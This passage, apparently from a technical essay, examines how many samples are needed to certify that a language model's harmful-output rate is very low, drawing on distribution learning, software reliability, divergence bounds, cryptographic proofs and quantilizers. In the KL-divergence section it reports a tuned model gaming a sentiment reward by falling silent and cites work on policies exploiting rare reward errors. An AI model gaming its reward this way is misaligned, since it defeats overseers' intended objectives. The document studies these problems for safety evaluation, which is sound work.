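For 1,000 outcomes and the same ε, this is about 350 trillion samples. Canonne also gives a lower bound of the same order, so any algorithm that has to work for every distribution over k outcomes needs on the order of k/ε² samples. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, for which the formula gives more than 10⁵¹¹ samples. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that no sample size works for every distribution if the number of outcomes is infinite.

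| Guarantee, with ε = one in a million and 95% confidence | Samples |
|---|---|
| One harmful set, with no harmful answer in the sample | 3 million |
| Every event over 1,000 outcomes that is absent from the sample | 700 million |
| Every threshold on a score, to within ε | 1.8 trillion |
| Every event over 1,000 outcomes, to within ε | 350 trillion |

Most of the difference comes from the square in ε², and much less from the number of events. The sample frequency of an event with probability q typically differs from q by about √(q(1 − q)/n). Reducing this error to one in a million takes 250 billion samples for an event with probability one half, but only one million for an event with probability one in a million. Kolmogorov and total variation distance require the same absolute accuracy for both, so nearly all the samples go into measuring common events to six decimal places, which doesn't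 help someone who only wants to know about harm.

The 700 million in the table is the number of samples needed to bound the probabilities of all absent events together, without requiring accuracy on common events. An event with probability above ε is absent from n samples with probability below exp(−nε), so (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε samples are enough to show that every absent event has probability at most ε. Covering all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ events instead of one multiplies the sample size by about 230. Also requiring accuracy ε on common events multiplies it by another 500,000.

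Testing many definitions of harm at once therefore takes relatively few extra samples. If 9.9 million samples contain no harmful answer under any of 1,000 definitions, each definition's rate is bounded by one in a million, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold together. The auditor has to fix the definitions before looking at the answers, since otherwise "harmful" could be defined as whatever the sample happens not to contain.

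### A limit for every method that sees only samples

No cleverer analysis of the same answers can reduce the requirement much below 3 million. The mixture that reached the additive bound shows why. Model A is never harmful, and model B answers as A does, except that with probability p it outputs a harmful text. The total variation distance between a batch of n answers from A and a batch of n answers from B is

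1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The total variation distance between the two batches is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It is at least this large because a batch from B contains a harmful answer with that probability, while a batch from A does so with probability 0. It is no larger because we can draw the two batches jointly so that they are identical whenever B's batch contains no harmful answer.

With n = 100,000 and p = one in a million, B's batch is clean with probability (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A clean batch from B has exactly the same distribution as a batch from A, so any method that always passes A must pass B at least 90% of the time. This holds whether the auditor counts harmful answers, trains a classifier on the batch or has experts read all 100,000 texts. An auditor willing to fail A, the harmless model, 5% of the time could catch B at most about 14% of the time.

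This result assumes that the auditor sees only samples and can't rule out B in advance. An auditor who also has access to the model's token probabilities can use importance sampling. Assumptions about what kind of distribution the model could be may let the auditor rule out B.

For a very large deployment, even direct testing becomes impractical. Suppose a developer wants a 99% chance that a billion independent queries produce no harmful answer. The harm probability p must then satisfy

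(1 − p)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99

so p can be at most about 10⁻¹¹. By the rule of three, certifying this with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10¹¹ samples, all of them clean. That is roughly 300 times as many answers as the deployment itself will produce, and the ratio is the same for a deployment of any size.

If generating and judging an answer costs a tenth of a cent, certifying a rate of one in a million costs about $3,000 and certifying 10⁻¹¹ costs about $300 million. For a small deployment like the internal tool with its 1,000 questions a week, certifying a 99% chance of a year without harm takes only about 15.5 million clean samples, which would cost about $15,500.

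### When the target belongs to a known class

Learning a distribution takes fewer samples if the learner already knows that it is one of N candidates. Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, restate a standard theorem for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm finds a distribution within total variation distance 3 · opt + 4ε of the truth, where opt is the distance from the truth to the nearest candidate, if the number of samples is at least

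(ln(3N²) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

The N² appears because the algorithm only has to compare candidates with each other. For each pair, it takes the set of outcomes that are more probable under one candidate than the other, and checks which candidate's probability for that set is closer to the fraction of samples that fall in it. This requires checking only about N² events instead of all 2ᵏ.

The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is finite even for an enormous class. Making 4ε equal to one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 250 trillion samples for a class of a million candidates, and less than twice as many for a class of a trillion. If the candidates are all the settings of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the number is about 2 × 10²³. Even with a finite class, the number of samples still grows as 1/ε², so the theorem needs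 far more samples than counting harmful answers does.

The theorem assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution and a list of candidates drawn up in advance. If the true distribution is not on the list, the term 3 · opt remains however many samples the learner draws. If the nearest candidate is at a distance of 0.001, the guarantee can never be better than 0.003, which is 3,000 times the rate the auditor wants to certify. If every candidate is harmless, the auditor needs no samples, but the certificate then depends entirely on the choice of candidates.

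In classification, an infinite class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way, and it also determines the required sample size up to constants. Lechner and Ben-David prove that no comparable quantity exists for learning distributions in total variation.

The construction uses distributions that put probability 1 − η on a single outcome, 0, and spread the remaining η evenly over an unknown subset of the numbers from 1 to n. A learner that always puts all the probability on 0 is within η of the truth without any data. But getting within η/8, with a failure probability of at most 1/7, takes at least n/4 samples, and n can be arbitrarily large. Combining such families with ever smaller η and ever larger n can produce a learnable class whose sample size grows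 faster than any chosen function as the permitted error shrinks. No whole-number dimension can therefore bound the sample size for every learnable class, because a dimension provides only a countable list of possible growth rates, and for any such list some function outgrows every rate on it.

They also rule out a weaker kind of characterization, called "finitary", that would only separate learnable classes from unlearnable ones. It would consist of a countable list of conditions, each of which can be established using finitely many members of the class. A class would be unlearnable exactly when it satisfies every condition on the list. VC dimension fits this pattern, with conditions such as "the class can label some set of ten points in every way".

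Suppose such a list exists for distributions. For each condition k, take an unlearnable class whose members all lie within 1/k of "always 0", and pick the finitely many members that establish the condition. The union of these finite sets satisfies every condition, so it would be unlearnable. But for any ε, all but finitely many of its members are within ε/2 of "always 0", so the class is essentially finite and the learner can succeed. This is a contradiction, so no such list exists.

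The constructions are artificial, but the difficulty comes from a part of the distribution with very little probability, which is also where rare harmful outputs are. Someone who wants to certify language models by learning them can't get the sample size from a general property of the class and has to prove a bound for that particular class. The direct test avoids this problem. In the example above, the total probability of all outcomes other than 0 is easy to estimate even when learning which outcomes they are is hopeless.

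### When samples are added or removed

A learner's samples may also come from a corrupted version of the distribution. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie et al., 2024) compares two kinds of corruption. In additive corruption, a fraction η of the samples comes from another, arbitrary distribution, as when spam gets into a text corpus. Subtractive corruption removes a fraction η of the original distribution's probability and rescales the rest, as a filter would.

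Every learnable class stays learnable under additive corruption, in the sense that the error can be brought down to a constant times the corruption rate η. The algorithm runs the original learner on every subset of the data of a suitable size, at least one of which contains no corrupted samples, and then selects among the results. This is far too slow to use because there are so many subsets. The guarantee is also limited by η. Even if the constant is 1, a corruption rate of 0.1% leaves an error guarantee no better than 0.001.

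Subtractive corruption can make a learnable class unlearnable. Ben-David and colleagues start with an unlearnable class and add to each distribution one special outcome that identifies it. A learner who sees this outcome knows the whole distribution, so the new class is learnable. If the corruption removes the special outcome, the learner faces the original unlearnable class again.

Subtraction is even more damaging to a direct test of harm. Removing the harmful millionth of model B's probability makes its samples identical to those of the harmless model A, so no number of samples can reveal the difference. An auditor who receives answers through a filter, or from a cleaned log, learns about the model and the filter together.

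In both of these cases, the corruption changes the distribution before sampling. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) considers an adversary who sees the samples first and then adds or deletes some. Such an adversary can make a learnable class unlearnable through additions alone. Deleting the points that distinguish one distribution from another might make their samples look alike, but adding similar points to samples from the other distribution leaves the learner equally unable to tell the two apart.

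Lechner and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and it needs an unlimited number of possible outcomes. They cite earlier work in which a learner can withstand an adaptive adversary by drawing a larger dataset, whose size depends on the logarithm of the number of outcomes, and using a random part of it. For 10⁵⁰⁰ texts that logarithm is only about 1,150, so the impossibility result probably has little relevance to models with a length limit. In practice, an auditor can more simply draw the answers directly from the model, so that nobody can change them.

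### The argument from software reliability

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that a critical system in a civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in 10⁹ hours. They don't consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a lifetime of 30 years would still have about a 0.1 probability of at least one such failure.

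They ask how much one can conclude from a long test without failures. Starting from a form of complete ignorance about the failure rate, they use Bayes' rule to find the probability that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will last another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000. For a 50% chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours, one must first observe 10⁹ of them, which takes about 114,000 years. The same calculation applies to queries. For a 99% chance that the next billion answers are harmless, one must first observe 99 billion harmless answers. This is about a third of the number from the rule of three, consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's remark that Bayesian and classical methods usually agree to within an order of magnitude unless the prior beliefs are very strong.

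Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1,141,550 years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. They also examine two ways of avoiding such long tests, both of which have counterparts in AI.

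One approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to these figures and found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Progress slows because the common faults appear early and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long test can give confidence that it hasn't. Retraining a model after each harmful answer presumably has the same problem, since the old model's clean answers are only indirect evidence about the new one.

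The other way is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, a majority vote fails on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than expected if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Butler and Finelli point out that one can't verify independence at very low rates either, because this requires observing joint failures, which are as rare as failures of the whole system. The same caution applies to a language model with an output filter. If the model produces harm once in 10,000 answers and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, the combined rate is at most one in ten million only if the filter does no worse on the harmful answers this model tends to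 produce than on those used to measure its miss rate.

Language models have one advantage over flight computers. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each could meet their target after an expected 16 days of testing. This exception covers a model for occasional use, such as the internal tool above, but not a chatbot with a billion queries a day, because testing it for 300 times its expected use would take more computing power than running it.

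### Adding prior evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes no prior knowledge of the system, but an assessor usually has some before testing. This knowledge is hard to use without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution over failure rates, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

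Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below one in ten million", and then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most some goal g, and let p be the larger rate that the assessor wants to certify. After n trials without failure, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above p. The confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

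θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The Bayesian figure is the probability that the rate is at most p, given the prior belief and the test result. The classical 95% means only that a system with a rate above p would have failed the test at least 95% of the time.

With p equal to one in a million and g ten times lower, 95% confidence takes about 5.7 million clean samples if θ is 10%, 3.3 million if it is 50%, and 830,000 if it is 90%. Prior evidence reduces the number needed, but even a belief of 90% still requires a little more than a quarter of the classical 3 million samples. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that the method could make testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high.

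If θ is 90% and no real system can have a failure rate below one in a billion, a single failure raises the number of samples needed for 95% confidence from 830,000 to about 7.7 million. Zhao and colleagues also ask for such a lower limit on the rate. After a failure, the worst-case prior places the good systems at this limit, where a failure would be extremely surprising, so the failure counts strongly against the system.

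The prior confidence also needs evidence to support it. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, or the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini had considered such records and found that if n earlier products all met their targets, and one starts from ignorance, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes are therefore enough for 90%. But someone must first show that each of the eight earlier models had a rate below one in ten million, which by the rule of three takes 30 million clean samples per model. The earlier models must also be similar to the new one in the ways that matter, which is hard to judge when a developer has changed the training data or the method.

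Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general formula for the worst-case probability that the next m trials have no failures. Suppose an assessor starts with a very strong prior, 90% confidence that a model's harm probability is at most 10⁻¹⁵. After a billion clean answers, the chance that the next billion are also clean is at least 97%, compared with 50% under a uniform prior. Reaching 99% takes about 3.4 billion clean answers with the strong prior and 99 billion with the uniform one.

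If the 90% confidence refers to a rate of at most 10⁻¹⁰, however, a model with exactly that rate has a 10% chance of producing harm in a billion queries, so no amount of clean testing can raise the worst-case probability of avoiding harm above about 90%. Nearly all the reduction in testing therefore depends on the belief that the model is almost perfect. A proof of correctness might support this belief for a conventional program, but the belief is much harder to defend for a language model that samples from its full next-token distribution, because such a model gives every text, including harmful text, a positive probability.

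The formula also assumes independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the result considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the case where a failure changes the probability that the next trial fails. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh meets the assumption if the queries are independent, but an agent that keeps memory between tasks may not.

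Developers can also collect some of the evidence after release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small initial deployment limits the possible damage and each period without failure justifies a larger deployment. If somebody checks the answers, this limits how much harm occurs before someone notices, but it doesn't make a clean record more likely. Under Littlewood and Strigini's ignorance prior, a model with a million clean answers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a billion without a harmful one, however many stages the developer uses.

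## Distances that do bound rare events, and what they cost

Total variation limits the difference between two harm probabilities. For a rare event the ratio matters more, and several other measures of closeness limit it to some degree. Let Q be the reference distribution, whose harm probability q = Q(H) we know, and let P be the distribution whose harm probability p = P(H) we want to bound. For a developer, Q is the safe source and P is the model. For an auditor, Q is the learned copy and P is the deployed model.

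### From a divergence to a single event

*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) derives bounds on p from several divergences with one simple method. The method replaces each output with a single bit, 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Applying the same mapping to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between the two one-bit distributions is at most the original divergence. It depends only on p and q, so setting it equal to the original divergence and solving for p gives the bound. The paper considers a different rare event, that a classifier does much better on its training data than on new data, but the method works for any event.

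The maximum divergence gives the strongest bound. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome:

D∞(P ‖ Q) = ln max over x of P(x) / Q(x)

*A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) restates the fact that the ratio of an event's probability under P to its probability under Q is at most the largest such ratio for any single output, so p ≤ exp(D∞) · q. This bound is purely multiplicative, so if no output is more than twice as likely under P as under Q, harm is at most twice as likely too, however rare it is.

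The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, averages the ratios instead of taking the largest:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = (1 / (α − 1)) · ln Σₓ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α)

It never decreases as α grows. It approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1 and the maximum divergence as α goes to infinity. Guan and colleagues' inequality for it is

p ≤ (exp(D_α) · q)^((α−1)/α)

The exponent weakens the bound. At order 2 the exponent is one half, so a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ gives a bound of at least 3 × 10⁻⁵. At order 10 the exponent is 0.9, which weakens the bound less. A higher order doesn't always give a tighter bound, because the divergence also grows with the order, and *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out that the bound is often tightest at an intermediate order.

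Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means one unit apart have a Rényi divergence of α/2. If an event has probability 10⁻⁹ under one of them, Q, then order 2 bounds its probability under the other by 5 × 10⁻⁵, and order 50 gives a useless bound above 1. The best order, about 6.4, gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is close to the true worst case of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The total variation distance between the distributions is 0.38, which barely constrains the probability of such an event, and their maximum divergence is infinite, so it gives no bound.

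Chi-squared divergence is Σₓ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1. It carries the same information as the Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals ln(1 + χ²). The one-bit method gives

p ≤ q + √(χ² · q)

Guan and colleagues state the simpler bound p ≤ √(q · (1 + χ²)), which drops a term and is about ten times weaker when χ² is 0.01 and q is very small. Chi-squared is also an average, so it can be small when the largest ratio isn't. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) gives this as an advantage of chi-squared over maximal leakage, which is built from largest ratios.

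The squared Hellinger distance is h² = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))². Some authors put a factor of one half in front, as *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures* (2026) does. Without the half, the event bound is

p ≤ (√q + h)²

When q is zero, this is h², an additive error. Hellinger distance can't do much better than total variation here, because h² is at most twice the total variation distance.

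### A factor plus a remainder

Differential privacy, the study of how to limit what a computation reveals about any one person's data, uses a mixed form. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) gives the standard definition: when two datasets differ in one record, the two output distributions must satisfy, for every event and in both directions,

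p ≤ M · q + δ

where the factor M is usually written as e^ε. For a given M, the smallest δ that works for every event is the hockey-stick divergence, the largest value of P(A) − M · Q(A) over all events A. As *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) notes, M = 1 gives total variation. The additive bound is therefore the mixed form with a factor of 1.

If all we know is that the total variation distance is at most 0.01, then δ has to be 0.01 however large a factor we allow. This is because the harmful text in the mixture that reached the additive bound has probability 0 under the reference, and multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0.

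Conversely, the mixed form can hold when total variation is large. An inequality in *Information Contraction* implies that if the mixed form holds both ways with M = 2 and a tiny δ, total variation is at most about one third, and it can be that large. An auditor could then use the mixed form to conclude that the probability of rare harm at most doubles, plus δ, but could learn nothing about rare harm from the distance of one third alone.

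The table sets each divergence to 0.01, except in the last row.

| Measure | Inequality for p | Bound when q = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | p ≤ q + 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | p ≤ (√q + 0.1)² | 0.01 |
| KL(Q ‖ P), reference first | p ≤ about 1 − e^(−0.01) | 0.01 |
| KL(P ‖ Q), reference second | p · (ln(p/q) − 1) ≤ 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chi-squared(P ‖ Q) | p ≤ q + √(0.01 · q) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
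| Rényi(P ‖ Q), order 10 | p ≤ (e^(0.01) · q)^0.9 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Maximum(P ‖ Q) | p ≤ e^(0.01) · q | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mixed form, M = 2, δ = 10⁻¹² | p ≤ 2q + 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

How close P and Q are at a value of 0.01 depends on the row. A maximum divergence of 0.01 means that P gives no text more than about 1.01 times its probability under Q, which is a far stronger condition than a total variation distance of 0.01.

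A formula in *Information Contraction* helps explain the order of the rows. It expresses KL, chi-squared and similar divergences as weighted sums of hockey-stick divergences over all factors M from 1 upwards. For outcomes that are more likely under P, the weight falls as M^−1.5 for Hellinger distance and as 1/M for KL(P ‖ Q), and stays constant for chi-squared. Total variation uses only M = 1. A harmful text that is a thousand times more likely under P than under Q shows up at large factors, so a divergence is sensitive to it only if it gives those factors some weight.

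### KL divergence in both directions

Language model training reduces the KL divergence from the data to the model. Suppose the data contain no harm at all and this divergence is 0.01 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). In the one-bit version, the data put probability 1 on "harmless" and the model puts 1 − p on it, so the divergence is −ln(1 − p). This can be at most 0.01, and therefore

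p ≤ 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.00995

That is about seven times tighter than the 0.07 that Pinsker's inequality gives, but it is still an additive bound. A mixture of safe text and one harmful text again reaches it exactly.

For an auditor, Kearns and colleagues' guarantee puts the reference second, because it limits the divergence from the truth to the copy. Suppose the copy's harm probability is 10⁻⁹ and the divergence is 0.01. The one-bit inequality is

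p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.01

and p can be as large as about 8 × 10⁻⁴. The copy would then underestimate harm by a factor of about 800,000. The logarithm of 800,000 is only 13.6, so each harmful output adds about 13.6 nats to the average, and harmful outputs make up less than a thousandth of all outputs. To conclude from this copy that the true rate is at most one in a million, the auditor would need a divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

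Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar inequality for individual answers in *The Coverage Principle*. The fraction of the target's answers whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N or more is at most KL / ln(N/e). With a KL divergence of 0.01 and N equal to a million, this bound is about 8 × 10⁻⁴. The paper is about rare good answers, such as correct solutions a model might find over many attempts, but the inequality applies equally to bad ones.

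A guarantee in the opposite direction, from the copy to the truth, would miss even more. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the target is a large bell curve with 90% of the probability and two small ones far out on either side with 5% each. The copy is a single bell curve that matches the large one. The total variation distance is at most 0.1 and the KL divergence from copy to target is at most 0.16, but the probability of the outer regions falls from about 0.1 under the target to roughly 10⁻⁹ under the copy. The KL divergence from target to copy is about 4.6 nats, so the 1994 guarantee would rule this copy out.

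For a developer, the safer direction puts the model first and the safe source second. If the source never produces harm, any finite divergence in this direction means that the model never does either. Developers use this direction in reinforcement learning, where they reward a model for good answers and penalize its KL divergence from a trusted "base" model. But the base model is usually itself a learned imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a tuned model can have infinite divergence from trusted humans even if it stays close to a base model that imitates them well. Suppose the humans never do harm, while the base model and the tuned model both do harm 0.5% of the time. The divergence from humans to base is about 0.005 and the divergence from tuned model to base is zero, but the divergence from tuned model to humans is infinite.

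By the one-bit inequality, if reinforcement learning allows a divergence of κ nats, that is enough to make an event of probability e^(−κ) certain. Ten nats is enough for an event with a probability of one in 22,000, and 20.7 nats for one in a billion. Cohen and colleagues tuned a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a limit of 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, the model used much of this divergence early to switch to saying nothing. This made the student's replies neutral, which earned a steady half of the maximum reward. Staying silent then added little divergence. A limit of 20 nats could easily look tight here, since it averages less than 0.1 per token.

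They also show that limiting total variation would be worse, even with a perfect base model. The tuned model would then raise the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed reward, the actions the limit was supposed to prevent.

A KL limit also does little to limit how bad the rare outputs are. Raising an event's probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000 adds only about 0.001 nats of KL divergence. If the reward for that event is mistakenly set to a million, the average reward rises by about 100. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes policies that stay close to the base model while exploiting rare but extreme errors in the reward. Bounding the reward prevents this problem.

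### What ratios cost in samples

An outcome with probability 10⁻⁹ has a 37% chance of not appearing in a billion samples. If it doesn't appear, a learner that uses sample frequencies gives it probability zero, and both the KL and the maximum divergence from truth to copy become infinite. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, for which the expected KL divergence of the fitted model is infinite after any number of tosses because the rare side always has some chance of never coming up.

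A language model gives every text a positive probability, so its divergences are finite, but its small probabilities can still be wrong. If an outcome's true probability is 10⁻⁹ and the copy gives it 10⁻¹², the outcome adds only about 7 × 10⁻⁹ nats to the KL divergence, even though the copy's probability is a thousand times too small. Estimating the true probability to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 occurrences, and therefore about 384 billion samples.

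Over whole texts, samples alone can't give a useful multiplicative guarantee. Suppose the target might give some unknown text a probability of one in a billion. If a billion samples don't include that text, the learner can't tell which text it is. To keep the ratio of the target's probability to the copy's at most 1,000 for every candidate, the copy has to give each one a probability of at least 10⁻¹². Because its probabilities can't sum to more than 1, it can do this for at most 10¹² texts, far fewer than the 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens. This problem doesn't arise for a single harmful set fixed in advance, but then the auditor could just count harmful answers directly.

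*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, by Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), concerns the total probability of everything absent from a sample. Good and Turing's classic estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that occurred exactly once. If words that occur only once make up 3% of a text, there is about a 3% chance that the next word will be new. The estimate has almost no bias, and its additive error is small in large samples. But Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator achieves arbitrarily small relative error for every distribution.

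The proof starts with outcomes whose probabilities keep halving, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits each outcome after the first into two parts, one with a quarter of the outcome's probability and the other with three quarters. The learner doesn't know which part is larger. At certain sample sizes, two such distributions have a fixed positive chance of producing identical samples even though their missing probabilities differ by a factor of 1.4. When that happens, any estimate must be wrong for at least one of the distributions.

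The constants in the theorem are tiny, and a factor of 1.4 would matter little in a safety audit. But the theorem shows that relative accuracy about unseen outcomes requires an assumption about the distribution's shape. For example, the Good–Turing estimate works when probabilities fall off like a power law, and other estimators work when the tail belongs to a known family.

Zhong and colleagues replace such an assumption with one about the learner. They want the copy to give every outcome at least a fixed fraction ψ of its true probability, which bounds the maximum divergence from truth to copy by ln(1/ψ). Their algorithm trains a generator, doubles the weight of the data points to which that generator gives too little probability, and trains another generator on the reweighted data. After several rounds, it combines all the generators in an equal mixture. In their illustration, if for every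 reweighted distribution there is a generator within a total variation distance of 0.1, then a mixture exists with ψ = 0.1. The true harm probability would then be at most ten times the mixture's.

This bound is multiplicative, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the generators can fit distributions concentrated on very rare outcomes. In practice the algorithm reweights a finite dataset, so it can raise the probability of rare texts in that dataset but not of harmful texts that nobody has sampled.

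Hellinger distance takes far fewer samples to learn than these ratios, and fewer than total variation. Rohatgi and colleagues recalled a guarantee for a class that contains the target. With a trillion candidates and 95% confidence, it brings h² down to one in a million after about 61 million samples. If the copy's harm probability is 10⁻⁹, the event bound then gives p ≤ 1.06 × 10⁻⁶. The comparable theorem for total variation needed more than 250 trillion samples. Hellinger distance needs fewer because the event bound uses h², which shrinks like 1/n, whereas the error in total variation shrinks like 1/√n. Counting harmful answers still takes only about a twentieth as many samples as the Hellinger guarantee, and it doesn't require the target to be in the class.

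Achieving a small KL divergence can take more samples than achieving a small Hellinger distance, because KL divergence grows with the length of the text. Chen and colleagues construct a class of models with a single unknown parameter. However the learner uses n samples to pick a model from this class, there is some target for which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter, where H is the number of tokens. For texts of 1,000 tokens, reliably getting below the 6 × 10⁻⁶ in the auditor's example would therefore take more than 40 million samples.

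### Forged signatures

Cryptographers have a similar problem, since attacks are supposed to succeed extremely rarely. *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Bai, Lepoint and colleagues, 2017) replaces total variation, which cryptographers call statistical distance, with Rényi divergence in several proofs. One of these proofs concerns BLISS, a digital signature scheme. To sign a message, a computer draws random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, using a table of stored probabilities. The table has finite precision, so the real signatures come from a slightly different distribution than the ideal ones. The proof has to show that the difference doesn't noticeably help a forger.

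Under a total variation bound, rounding could raise the forger's chance of success by as much as the distance between the real and ideal distributions. That distance therefore has to be smaller than the success probabilities the proof is meant to rule out. At a security level of 192 bits, where an attack should take about 2¹⁹² units of work per expected success, this requires storing each probability to 192 bits.

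The maximum divergence requires only a small relative error. If each stored probability is off by a relative error of at most 2^(−b), and an attack involves N random draws in total, the forger's chance rises by a factor of at most

(1 + 2^(−b))^N

For 2⁴² signatures, N is about 2⁵⁶, and 57 bits are enough to keep the factor below 2. A forger who succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ against the ideal scheme then succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁹ against the real one. The table shrinks from 4,032 bits to 1,197.

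An earlier proof with KL divergence needed 97 bits. The KL bound is additive, which makes it useless for a very unlikely forgery, so the proof applies it to an attack repeated against enough independent keys that the overall chance of success is at least 63%. KL divergence sometimes requires fewer bits than the maximum divergence. In a version of BLISS with 128-bit security and 2⁶⁴ signatures, it requires 65 bits and the maximum divergence requires 79, because the relative errors multiply over more draws.

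Rényi divergence is also less suited to problems where the attacker only has to tell two things apart. Random guessing already succeeds half the time, so a guarantee that the success probability at most doubles still allows an attacker who always succeeds. Bai and colleagues found a way around this for problems where anyone can generate new examples of both kinds. *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching* still uses both Hellinger distance and Rényi divergence to study Falcon, another signature scheme.

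Bai and colleagues can bound the ratio because they know both distributions exactly, rather than estimating them from samples. A developer is sometimes in a similar position. Suppose a faster version of a model changes each next-token probability by a relative error of at most 0.001, in every context. Over 1,000 tokens, the harm probability then rises by a factor of at most 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Total variation bounds of 0.001 per token would add up to 1 over the same length, which puts no limit on the harm probability. Proving the relative error bound for every context would be hard, but it involves only two known programs.

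### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer gets a multiplicative bound from the way it chooses actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, presents it as a safer alternative to an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent may find a strange action that scores well only because its utility function leaves something out. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, for example the actions a human might take, ranks them by expected utility, and draws at random from the top share s. (Most writers call this share q.)

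Any event A then has probability at most 1/s times its base probability. The top share has total probability s under the base distribution, so restricting to it multiplies the probability of each action inside by 1/s and removes the rest:

P(A) = Base(A and top share) / s ≤ Base(A) / s

With s = 0.01, a harmful action with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ has a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ under the quantilizer. The maximum divergence from the quantilizer to its base is ln(1/s), or 4.6 nats here. For any nonnegative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is also at most 1/s times the base's, even if the cost has no upper limit. A total variation bound can't guarantee this for unbounded costs. *When to use quantilization* describes this as protection against an implicit loss that the agent's explicit utility function leaves out. Taylor also proves that no other strategy with the same limit on cost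 achieves a higher expected utility.

Drawing 100 actions from the base and taking the best has a similar guarantee. The chosen action can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is, and the probability of that is at most 100 times the probability that a single draw from the base is harmful.

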